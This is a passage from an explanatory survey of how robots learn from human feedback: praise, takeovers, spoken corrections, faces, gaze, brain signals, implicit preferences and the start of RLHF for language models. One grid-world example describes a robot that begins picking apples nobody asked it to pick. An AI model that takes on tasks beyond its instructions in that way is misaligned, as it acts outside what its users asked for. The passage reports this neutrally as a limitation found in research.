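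If the feedback equals the advantage, these updates lead to a policy that no small change would improve. A very different policy may still be better. People can only estimate the advantage, since they have to guess the robot's policy by watching it.

### Five behaviours on a physical robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds, while one of the researchers gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. COACH applied each signal to the robot's action about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. The weight halved about every half second for +1 and −1 but took nearly four minutes to halve for +4, so one press of +4 could reinforce a whole sequence of actions.

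The robot learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. They included following a pink ball, backing away from it and moving back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. For one behaviour, the trainer used a method from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave feedback of +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

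TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several lessons, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer gave many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, then taught the robot to move towards the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this once, and the robot drove forward. TAMER had predicted a large reward for staying, so the one small reward lowered that prediction below the one for moving. In COACH, by contrast, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

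These demonstrations are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about ordinary users. The only trainer was an expert who knew how the algorithm worked, and the researchers reported no success rates and designed the image features around the two coloured objects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to learning from raw images, but tests it in the video game Minecraft, not on a robot.

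COACH is also less reliable when people give other kinds of feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can settle on a poor policy if people reward immediate results, because the original update leaves out the discount factor. They added the factor and proved that the new version also works when people mark each action as right (1) or wrong (0). That proof assumes the 1s can continue forever, so it doesn't rule out the praise loop in a task that ends at the goal.

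### The other COACH: "more" and "less"

Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar developed a different method with the same acronym, Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans. The person says which way to change the action instead of judging it. If the arm moves the cup at 0.5 metres per second and the person says "less", training lowers the speed the policy outputs in similar situations. If the person said "bad", the robot would have to work out whether it had moved too fast, too slowly or in the wrong direction.

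*Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) explains that the classic version also learns to predict the person's advice and uses the prediction to set the size of each change. It needs no reward function or value estimates, but the person must know which way to adjust the action. This is easy for speed but harder for the seven joints of an arm.

### Combining scores with takeovers

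Praise may be more useful when a person can also take control of the robot than on its own. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2022), Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues combined praise with takeovers in a system called CEILing. The robot starts with ten demonstrations and then practises. The system labels everything the robot does as good by default. If the robot makes a mistake that the person can easily fix, they take over for a moment. If the mistake is harder to fix, they press a button to mark what follows as bad until they press it again. The robot is then trained to imitate the good stretches, with extra weight on the corrections, and the bad stretches are ignored.

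Twelve people tested this and several alternatives on four simulated tasks, including closing a microwave and unplugging a charger. Each method added 100 practice attempts to the same ten demonstrations, except in the two rows that used demonstrations alone.

| What the robot learned from | Average success (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 10 demonstrations alone | 38 |
| Good and bad labels | 49 |
| Takeovers only (HG-DAgger) | 73 |
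| Takeovers and everything in between | 85 |
| Takeovers and the good stretches in between (CEILing) | 92 |
| 100 demonstrations alone | 75 |

Labels alone helped a little, but much less than takeovers. This wasn't a test of TAMER or COACH, because a "bad" label only removed data and didn't make the action less likely. The last improvement, from 85% to 92%, is small compared with the variation between users. People marked only 1% to 7% of steps as bad, mostly when they couldn't recover the robot by steering, for example after it knocked an object out of reach.

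On a physical arm, CEILing averaged 88.5% over four other tasks, compared with 83% for the version that kept everything between takeovers. The researchers didn't test labels alone on the arm because the resulting policies had performed too poorly in simulation to be safe.

Newer systems for physical arms still use evaluation, but often don't ask a person to judge each action. HIL-SERL relies on its success classifier, and Res-HIL treats each takeover as mild blame. RECAP, a method for improving large robot models, uses advantage as COACH does, but estimates it with a neural network.

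## Can spoken guidance replace hands-on control?

Telling the coffee arm "less" changes one number, such as its speed. A sentence like "close the laptop first, then bring the cup" names two actions and their order, but the robot still has to turn them into movements. Many systems do this by splitting the robot's policy in two. A *high-level policy* takes in camera images and selects a short instruction, such as "pick up the cup". A *low-level policy*, trained to imitate demonstrations labeled with similar instructions, turns the instruction and the images into movements. After a few seconds, the high-level policy selects an instruction again.

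Because the two levels communicate in ordinary language, a person can take the place of the high level. If the cup is heading for the laptop, the owner can say "go round the left side", and the low level follows that instruction instead of the high level's. The owner doesn't need to touch the controls or know how to move seven joints. The system can also store the camera images with the owner's words as an example of what the high level should have chosen, just as HG-DAgger stores a person's corrective movements.

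Occasional spoken corrections matter most in long tasks. If a task has five steps and the robot completes each one 90% of the time, it finishes the whole task 59% of the time. If corrections fix half of the failures, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the robot finishes the whole task 77% of the time.

Speech can only trigger movements that the robot's low-level controller has already learned to connect with words. If every demonstration had the label "carry the cup to the coaster", the instruction "two centimetres to the left" will probably have no useful effect, and the owner will have to take the controls.

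### Yell At Your Robot

In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of spoken guidance on ALOHA, a low-cost two-armed robot that had to pack three objects into a small ziploc bag, scoop trail mix ingredients into a bag, and scrub gummy bears off a plate.

The low-level policy learned from teleoperated demonstrations. Operators said what they were about to do and then did it, while software transcribed their speech. They pressed one foot pedal to mark a new step and another to mark a correction, so the researchers could delete the segment before each correction and avoid teaching the robot the mistake. The researchers also ran early versions of the policy, looked for moments when an operator wished they could tell the robot to adjust its gripper, and collected demonstrations of those adjustments. The data for the bag task eventually included 1,200 different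 instructions.

During an attempt, the high level picks one of the known instructions every four seconds. A person can interrupt with "stop" and then say something like "move a bit to the left" or "use the sponge to open the bag wider". The low level acts on the correction at once. The system saves the correction with the images, starting two seconds before the interruption to allow for reaction time. Later training teaches the high level to issue similar corrections by itself and leaves the low level unchanged.

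| Task | Original success at each stage (%) | Gain with a person speaking (points) | Gain alone, after training on the speech (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bag with one, two, three items | 65, 20, 0 | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Trail mix with one, two, three ingredients | 55, 35, 20 | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Plate and sponge ready, plate clean | 85, 60 | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so a gain of 15 points means three more successes. Any single gain could be luck, but success rates rose at every stage of all three tasks.

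Before the extra training, the high level hardly ever issued corrections, although its data contained plenty. Afterwards, it issued instructions to open the gripper wider before trying a grasp again and to move the sponge to parts of the plate it had missed. Simpler substitutes for the high level did badly. A fixed script of the best known sequence of instructions scored up to 30 points below the original policy because it couldn't react to mistakes. GPT-4V, a general vision-language model of the time, gave instructions such as lowering a gripper already touching the table.

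The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research. But operators like them had also collected the demonstrations, so they probably had a good idea of which phrases the robot knew, which a new owner wouldn't have.

The robot was far from perfect even when a person guided it with spoken instructions, and after training it did nearly as well on its own. Because the person's instructions were already close to the best possible, Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from a better low-level policy, the part of the system that carries out the instructions.

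### A low level that knows more words

The next system Shi led, Hi Robot (2025), improved the high level instead. It used a vision-language model, a large network pretrained on images and text, to interpret requests such as "Could you make me a vegetarian sandwich?" and objections such as "that's not trash". The model chooses the next step and sends it to the low level as a short instruction. This makes the robot better at working out what people want, but it doesn't help when the low level can't perform the step.

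Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, worked on that problem. Their low level is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They started from an existing set of demonstrations on a small robot arm, with 38,000 labels like "put the carrot in the pot". Vision models located the objects and the gripper in the recordings, and a language model then described each piece of each demonstration in several ways:

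- as a subtask, such as "reach for the carrot"
- as a motion, such as "move left"
- as a path for the gripper through the camera image
- as a point in the image, such as "grasp the object at" a pair of pixel coordinates
- as a mixture of these.

This produced nearly two million commands without a single new demonstration.

A person then acted as the high level of the system. They had to wait at least two seconds between commands, so they couldn't steer the arm continuously. The robot solved nearly all the tasks when the person could use every kind of command. When they were limited to one kind, the best choice depended on the task. Pointing worked best with unfamiliar objects, because the robot can grasp an object without knowing its name. Motion commands worked best for tasks involving left and right. Ordinary task and subtask descriptions, which most two-level systems rely on, were not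 the best option in any category.

Next, the researchers replaced the person with the vision-language model Gemini 3.0, which received the recent images and commands and could switch to another kind of command when one failed. On a set of multi-step tasks, the robot completed 84% of the steps on average, compared with 64% when Gemini could use only subtasks and 48% for a standard VLA with no high level. One failure illustrates the difference. The robot kept reaching for a toy mushroom when told to reach for a hammer. A high level limited to subtasks can detect this mistake, but it can only tell the robot to drop the mushroom and reach for the hammer again. With motion commands, Gemini could send the gripper up and to the right, where the hammer was.

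### Talking a robot through an air fryer

In April 2026, the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a VLA with about five billion parameters that people can coach through unfamiliar tasks. Its training data include demonstrations on many robots, videos of people, and robots' own attempts, including runs from the company's earlier RECAP system. The data describe both the current step and the overall task, and include labels for speed, quality and mistakes, so the model can learn from poor attempts without copying them when someone asks for good ones. During training, the researchers randomly left out some of these descriptions and labels so that the model can work without all of them. A person or a learned high-level policy can provide the description of the current step.

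Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, coached a robot through three kitchen tasks for which the model had no robot demonstrations: loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, emptying an air fryer onto a plate, and toasting a bagel. They awarded points for completing steps in each task. Loading the air fryer was worth four points, one each for opening the fryer, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. Toasting the bagel was worth seven, including points for turning the toaster oven's knob and fetching a plate from an overhead cabinet.

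Physical Intelligence's own account, *π0.7* (2026), describes three stages in getting a robot to load an air fryer. Given only the instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". Finally, the researchers used several coached attempts to train a high-level policy to predict the next instruction from the camera images, the task and the instructions so far. The robot could then do the task without a person coaching it.

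Ai and colleagues tried the last stage on five tasks. On all of them, the robot performed about as well alone as it did with a live coach, and nobody had to teleoperate it to collect data for the new task. The company's previous models performed very poorly with the same kind of coaching because they couldn't follow the instructions well enough. This fits the conclusion in *Yell At Your Robot* that the low-level policy limits what speech can achieve.

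The paper reports that π0.7 succeeds 60% to 80% of the time on unseen tasks or combinations of task and robot, and often more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. The wording of the instructions can also matter a great deal. Shi, who now works at Physical Intelligence, recalled an early air-fryer experiment that succeeded 5% of the time, then 95% after about half an hour spent improving the explanation, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. Shi didn't say how many trials there were, but if these figures are close to typical, owners would have to learn how to coach their robots.

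It is also unclear how new the air fryer was to the robot. Physical Intelligence searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from a public dataset with a different arm. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* notes that in the public data, the arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. The company considers these recordings quite different from what its robot did, but concedes that nobody can be sure which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data. Coaching is useful either way, since it got the robot to finish a job it couldn't finish from one command. But the result doesn't show that a person can talk a robot through a movement unlike any it has learned.

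### Does the coach have to be a person?

In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model do the coaching in a simulated kitchen. They had noticed that robot policies with success rates of 79% and 86% on single skills often stalled partway through longer tasks.

They saved 500 of these stalled situations and restarted the robot from each one with different instructions. With the original task instruction, it completed the next step about 3% of the time. This rose to about 13% when the instruction named the correct next step. Most attempts still stayed stuck, so a missing instruction can't have been the only problem. Rewording the original instruction made little difference, and naming the wrong step made the robot less likely to finish the task.

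The coach chose each step from a short list prepared for the task. Using only camera images, it achieved 91% of the improvement that came from always naming the correct step. The researchers then collected recordings of successful coached attempts, replaced the step-by-step instructions with the original task instruction, and trained the policy on these recordings. Unlike π0.7, the resulting policy runs without a high-level system to choose its steps.

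| Policy | Success on 18 long tasks (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 47.4 |
| Original, with the coach choosing every instruction | 41.9 |
| Trained on more human demonstrations | 49.4 |
| Trained on its own successes without a coach | 51.9 |
| Trained on coached successes, coach sees images | 56.8 |
| Trained on coached successes, coach reads the simulator's data | 59.3 |

The second row shows the risk of constant advice. The coach rescued some attempts but diverted others that would have succeeded without it. A person who speaks up only when something goes wrong may avoid much of this harm. Training also avoids it because the researchers kept only the successful attempts. The relabelling was essential, since success reached only 51.7% without it.

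### Changing the goal instead of the next step

If a robot's owner says "slower" or "further from the laptop", they probably want the change to last beyond the next few seconds. They are comparing what the robot did with what they would have liked.

Bıyık's group, in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), trained a network to represent trajectories and remarks as vectors in the same space. "Slower" corresponds to a direction from any trajectory towards slower ones. The robot can move its current trajectory in that direction. It can also update its reward model, because the remark implies that the person prefers trajectories in that direction. Unlike a plain choice of Path B, "further from the laptop" also gives the person's reason. In the group's user studies, people rated behaviour learned from such remarks about 24% higher than behaviour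 learned from plain choices, and teaching was about 11% more time-efficient.

When a remark concerns a feature the robot lacks, FLEX, the MIT system from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, can add that feature in code. If the coffee arm measures only the length of its path and the owner types "keep it away from electronics", the new code might calculate the distance from the cup to the nearest electronic device. That calculation would also include a phone that appears on the desk next week.

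### One sentence, half a second

Speech can also change the robot's movement directly. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) presents CorrectVLA, a system for robots that make roughly the right movement but reach a little too far or push too weakly. A person watches one failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into an axis, a direction, a size and a time window. On the next attempt, the system adds that movement to the VLA's commands during the window, and the VLA controls the rest of the attempt alone.

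The added movement grows from zero and shrinks back to zero by the end of the window. "More" means it peaks at 50% to 80% of the largest step the controller allows. Suppose the coffee arm receives 20 commands a second, each of which can move it by up to 1 cm, and the owner asks for "up more" for one second. With a peak of 60% and a steady rise and fall, the correction lifts the cup by about 6 cm, unless the policy's own commands counteract it.

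The researchers tested this on a physical arm after moving its base, which made it miss its grasps.

| Task after the move | Successes without correction | With correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick and place, familiar object (two versions) | 10 of 30 in each | 30 of 30 in each |
| Pick and place, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Folding a shirt, stacking boxes | 0 of 30 in each | 0 of 30 in each |

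The pick-and-place results are impressive for so little input. Each set of 30 attempts was split into three runs of ten, and the researchers spent 40 to 80 seconds writing one correction for each failing run. The last row also matched their expectations, since a small correction can't provide a plan and the robot never got past the first step of these tasks.

In simulation, the corrections fixed 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. The researchers didn't test simple retries, so some of those attempts might have succeeded on a second try without a correction. Applying a correction to every attempt can also do harm. In a task with a microwave, one correction fixed 5 of 9 failures but caused 8 of 41 previously successful attempts to fail.

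Kwon and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model, watch the same failures and write the same kind of correction. Its corrections fixed none of the failures in up to ten attempts each. GPT-5 mini is a small model and the prompt was simple, so better models may do better. However, the researchers cite a test in which the much stronger GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly and misjudged heights, angles and timing even when it seemed to understand the task. Together with the *CoachSI* results, this suggests that current models can often choose a robot's next action but are much worse at specifying how far it should move.

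CorrectVLA only replays the correction without learning anything, so if someone moves the robot's base again, they may have to write another sentence. In *OopsieRecover*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) try to make corrections last by capturing the reason for a failure. Their method turns a handful of corrective demonstrations into costs that steer a VLA away from the same kind of mistake. They report that it carries over to new objects and scenes, though someone still has to demonstrate the recovery.

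### Which one is the middle bowl?

Spoken guidance depends on the robot understanding the words as the speaker meant them. Kwon and colleagues sorted the failures of two VLAs on 90 simulated tasks. Misunderstood instructions were the largest group, at 47% of the failing instructions for one model and 50% for the other. For example, when asked for "the middle bowl", the robot took the one in the middle of the camera image instead of the one in the middle of the row on the table. Errors in how far or how hard to move, the only kind that CorrectVLA can fix, made up 22% to 23%. One person did all the sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain.

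Short commands are often ambiguous too. The VLA that Chen and colleagues trained usually responds to "move left" by moving left and down, towards something it can pick up. This helps when there is one object on the left, but not when there are two.

One remedy for incomplete instructions is to give the robot a picture. "Open the fridge door" leaves out how to grip the handle, so π0.7 can use a second model to generate an image of what the cameras should see once the step is done. The second model generates a new image when the instruction changes or after four seconds. It has to interpret the same words, but it has learned from many images and videos from outside robotics. The generated images were critical when Ai and colleagues asked the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because its training data only showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave.

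A person can also guide a robot by pointing. In the experiment where a person filled the high-level role, Chen and colleagues let them pause the robot and click on the object in its camera image. The near-perfect results therefore relied partly on these clicks. Shi and colleagues suggest that robots should learn to follow pointing and other gestures, which their own system couldn't do.

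## What can a robot learn from faces, gaze and other indirect signals?

Pushes, comparisons and spoken corrections all require someone to decide to teach the robot. But the owner of the desk may wince as the cup passes over the keyboard, or glance nervously at the laptop. These are *indirect signals*, behaviour that carries information about what the person wants even though it isn't meant as teaching. They take no extra effort from the person, but the robot has to work out what they refer to.

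### Faces

A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, so assigning each expression a fixed meaning won't work well. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to interpret people's reactions instead. They showed 17 people a simulated bus driving around a grid. The bus earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the bus's score, so they had a reason to care, but nobody asked them to teach or react.

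Software measured the viewers' facial movements and head position 30 times a second. The researchers knew the value of each event, so they could train the network to predict it from the viewer's reactions shortly before and after the event. The network receives no information about what the bus did, so in principle it can also evaluate a different robot.

Six of the researchers first tried to rank the three kinds of object by value themselves, by watching each viewer's face beside a disguised version of the game. They averaged 0.21 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average score from guessing. The best scored 0.57, the only result clearly better than guessing, and one did worse than guessing.

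The trained network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on new recordings of the same viewers. In a live test with ten new people, the bus used their reactions to update its estimate of each object's value and adjusted its driving to match. It scored better than random driving with nine of the ten, though random driving is a weak baseline. With seven of them, it came to favour values that lead to the best possible driving.

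Cui and colleagues then applied the network to recordings of people watching a real robot arm sort rubbish. It ranked eight of the arm's movements with a score of 0.70, but only after averaging the reactions of up to 14 people, whereas a home robot can usually observe only one or two. The people in the recordings had also supplied training data.

The viewers also sat in an isolated room with nothing to do but watch. In a kitchen, a person may frown because of an email rather than anything the robot did. The researchers warn that the same technique could infer people's beliefs about sensitive topics without their consent, and that people who know about it could fake their reactions to manipulate a robot.

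### Gaze

Where a person looks can help a robot find what matters in a scene. If the owner keeps glancing at the laptop while the cup moves, the laptop is probably relevant, though the glances don't show whether the cup should go near it or stay away. Gaze could therefore complement a push by suggesting which of the resulting changes the person wanted.

*Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction with Humans*, by Bıyık, includes gaze among the kinds of feedback that robots can learn from. For example, ViSaRL (2024), by Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, uses human saliency, the parts of an image that draw people's attention, to guide reinforcement learning from images. This addresses the problem that most of what a camera records has nothing to do with the task, but the robot still needs a reward from another source.

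### Brain signals

When people notice a mistake, even someone else's, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. Electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, can usually detect it within half a second. *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, 2017) used this response to correct a robot while it moved.

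In one experiment, a light showed a person which of two objects was the right one, and a Baxter robot moved its arm sideways towards one of them. The system recorded 0.8 seconds of the person's brain activity, took up to 0.03 seconds to classify it, and switched the arm to the other object if it detected an error. Of the twelve untrained participants, seven only watched and five could influence the robot. The researchers left out one of those five because he had been meditating.

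With the data from people who could influence the robot, the classifier was right 64% of the time, compared with 56% for chance. That figure comes from analysis after the experiment, and performance during it was lower. In this task, the robot ends up at the right object exactly when the classifier is right. But the researchers had programmed Baxter's first choice to be right 70% of the time, so it would have done better by ignoring the person's brain. (They had tuned the classifier to treat a missed error as worse than a false alarm, which may account for part of this.)

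A second signal was more promising. When the robot misread the person and switched away from the right object, the person's brain produced a response about twice as large. The classifier identified these cases with 87% accuracy, compared with 58% by chance. The researchers found this signal in the recordings afterwards and had not yet used it to control the robot.

A later paper, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), uses brain signals to train a policy for a simulated arm that has to move a can past obstacles. At each step, the arm received a reward of 1 minus the estimated probability that a person had perceived an error, in addition to rewards for success and penalties for collisions. Late in training, it succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with none without the brain signal and 54% with a detailed reward written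 by hand. However, the brain signals were recordings of 12 people who had watched a different robot, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports that these brain signals also speed up learning for a seven-joint robot arm reaching past obstacles, though the benefit depends on how heavily they are weighted in the reward. None of these experiments with faces or brains tested a robot in an ordinary home or workplace, where people move around and have other things to think about.

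### An unbroken vase

A robot can learn something about people's wishes before it meets anyone. Suppose someone tells a household robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase on the direct path. The vase is intact even though people have been using the room, so someone has probably been walking around it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. For each possible reward function, it considers everything the person might have done before the robot arrived:

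P(room as it is now | reward) = sum of P(past behaviour | reward) over all pasts that end with the room as it is now

The algorithm then looks for the reward function that makes the room's current state most probable. Suppose that people who don't care about the vase knock it over on 70% of their trips, and people who do care knock it over on 5%. After one trip, the vase is intact with probability 0.3 if the person doesn't care and 0.95 if they do. A robot that started at even odds should be 76% sure that the person cares, or 97% sure if it knows that the person has made three trips. The carpet looks the same wherever people walk, so the robot learns almost nothing from it.

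The robot acts on a weighted sum of this inferred reward and the one its user specified. Shah and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, and it worked in four. In one, a rule that penalises every change to the room made the robot step on a moving toy train to keep it in one place, whereas the new method left the train alone. In another, the robot had no instructions, but it saw two apples in a basket beside some trees and began picking more. Users may not want a robot to take on tasks they didn't give it.

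The robot failed when a vase was far from the person's route but directly on its own. The person had never needed to avoid the vase, so the robot inferred nothing about it and broke it. When the algorithm wasn't given the person's starting point, it considered more possible routes, and the robot avoided the vase.

The result also depends on how long the robot assumes the person has been in the room. It learns little if it assumes too short a time. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid but may miss what to do, because it infers that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps can't care much about apples.

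These grid worlds were small enough to list every possible past, and the algorithm knew in advance how they worked and which features mattered. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list with neural networks that simulate backwards from the present, and its algorithm also learned the features. From a single moment of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, including the speeds of its joints, the algorithm could work out how to reproduce the skill. The paper also points out a basic limit of the approach, which is that different preferences can lead to the same state. For example, a messy room may belong to someone who likes mess or to someone who is too busy to clean.

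### One formula for many signals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, noticed that most of these inferences have the same structure. The person does one thing when they could have done others, and they are more likely to do what serves their reward better. The robot needs a list of the person's options and a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

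P(c) = exp(β × R(c)) / sum of exp(β × R(option)) over all options

R(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option. Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational. With two options and β = 1, this choice rule is the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Signal | What the person could have done | Behaviour the robot compares |
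| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | Picked either path | The two paths |
| Push | Pushed the arm in any direction, or not at all | The planned path, bent by each possible push |
| Switching off | Pressed the button or left the robot running | Stopping here for good, or finishing the plan |
| Demonstration | Steered the arm along any path | All of those paths |
| Praise or blame | Said "good" or "bad" | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
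| State of a room | Left the room in any other state | The past actions that would lead to each state |

The off switch shows why the options matter. Suppose the coffee arm is following Path A, and its owner switches it off after 0.4 metres, at the edge of the laptop. This means giving up the delivery, so delivery now needs a reward, say 2. As before, each metre of travel subtracts 1, and each second over the laptop subtracts either 1 or nothing.

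- If the laptop matters, stopping scores −0.4 and finishing scores 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. The owner should press the button with probability 0.65.
- If it doesn't, stopping still scores −0.4 but finishing scores 2 − 1 = 1, and the probability is 0.20.

One press raises the robot's estimate of the probability that the laptop matters from 50% to 77%. A conventional robot would just stop, and might make the same mistake when someone turned it on again.

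The account fits deliberate signals better than involuntary ones, such as a wince or an error-related potential, so it makes sense that the systems that read faces and brain activity use data to learn what these signals mean. Jeon and colleagues don't claim that their formula covers every kind of feedback.

### Combining signals

Every signal gives a probability for each reward function, so a robot can combine several signals by multiplying their probabilities. The owner's choice of Path B alone made the robot 68% sure that the laptop matters. Adding the press of the off switch raises that to 88%. This assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is known. If the owner chose B only because the switch incident had just made them nervous, the robot would count some of the evidence twice.

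A robot can also choose which kind of feedback to ask for by estimating which would teach it most. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were most informative at first and comparisons later. This is plausible, because a demonstration is a choice among all possible paths and can rule out many reward functions at once. A comparison rules out fewer, but the robot can choose one that targets what it is still uncertain about. DemPref, a method from Bıyık and colleagues, likewise learns a rough reward function from demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons.

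Most methods for combining feedback this way need a list of features. Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* removes that requirement by turning everything into comparisons:

1. When the person demonstrates a path, the system generates smooth random variations of it and assumes that the person's own path is better than all of them.
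2. When the person corrects part of a movement, the system assumes that the correction is better than both the robot's original movement and random variations of the correction.
3. When the person ranks the robot's attempts, the system uses the ranking directly.

Three neural networks learn a reward from these comparisons, and a planner looks for the path with the highest average score. The robot doesn't need trial and error, which could be dangerous while a person's hands are on the arm. It can also ask the person to compare paths that the three networks score differently.

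Mehta and Losey tested this with 15 people, five on each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to a table, keeping the arm away from the person, and scooping and pouring with a cup. Everyone taught the robot with four methods and gave each method six inputs. The unified learner received two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. Two other methods received six demonstrations each, and the last received two demonstrations and four comparisons.

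On the task of staying away from the person, the unified learner came significantly closer to the ideal path than all three alternatives. On the other two tasks, it significantly beat two of them, but not the method that only imitated the person. Participants thought it had learned the task better than the others. They didn't find it significantly easier to teach or clearly prefer mixing kinds of feedback, so the argument for mixing is how well the robot learned.

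The researchers also used simulated people to test robots that were given features. When a robot had all the right features, methods that relied on them did as well as the unified learner or better. In a test with 500 simulated people, DemPref lacked one of three features, and it got worse as it received more comparisons because it attributed every answer to the two features it had. The unified learner, which had no list of features, did better.

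### What if people don't choose like this?

The formula treats mistakes as random, but people's habits, physical limits and false beliefs push their choices in the same direction every time. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone whose demonstrations all stop short of the goal because they can't reach the far side of a table. More demonstrations would only make the robot more certain of the wrong goal. Bıyık adds that demonstrations are unreliable even in driving, which most people think they do reasonably well.

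Even if the errors are random, the robot has to assume a value of β. The owner's single choice of Path B over Path A shows how much depends on it:

| Assumed β | Robot's belief that the laptop matters |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 5 | 93% |

If β is too low, the robot learns slowly and wastes the person's time, but if it is too high, the robot can learn something false from a slip of the finger.

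A robot can't estimate β from a person's behaviour alone, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged. Reversing the signs of both does too, so a person who wants the laptop safe and chooses well behaves exactly like one who wants it soaked and chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this in 2018. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) summarises the result as showing that observation alone can't reveal both how rational people are and what they want. The designer has to add an assumption that the data can't supply, such as the reasonable one that people usually don't work against their own goals.

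The robot can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn from *which* kind of feedback a person uses. If the owner switches the arm off instead of pushing it, perhaps no small correction would have been enough. But an owner who doesn't know that pushing is allowed isn't choosing between the two. The researchers warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

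One possible safeguard is to check one kind of feedback against another. A person who can't reach across the table can still watch two movements and say that the one reaching the far side is better. Mehta and Losey propose that robots could use disagreements between kinds of feedback to work out which are biased, but they have not yet built a system that does this.

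## How does this compare with the way language models are trained from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) started with simulated robots and video games, in the work of Christiano and colleagues, though most people who have benefited from it have done so through a chatbot. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method further back, to TAMER and COACH, and says it moved to text in 2019. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Christiano's team called their approach preference-based reinforcement learning, and papers about language models later popularized the name "RLHF".

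### From ranked answers to a chatbot

A language model is already a policy, because it maps the text so far to a probability for every possible next token. But a model trained only on web pages just continues text. When asked for the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany instead of answering.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the feedback.

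1. **Supervised start.** Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset covered about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Comparisons.** For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the model. Ranking four answers gives 6 comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.
3. **Reward model.** A second language model, with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number, learned to score answers. Training fitted its scores to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula.
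4. **Policy optimisation.** The chatbot answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. This stage needed no new human labels.

The last stage includes a penalty for straying from the starting model. Training tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the current model's answer, and r is the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the probability of that answer under the current model, π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and it grows as the two models' probabilities become more different.

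Suppose someone has spilled coffee on a laptop and asks for help. The starting model can give only two answers, "switch it off" (probability 20%) and "put it in rice" (80%), and the reward model scores them 2 and 0.

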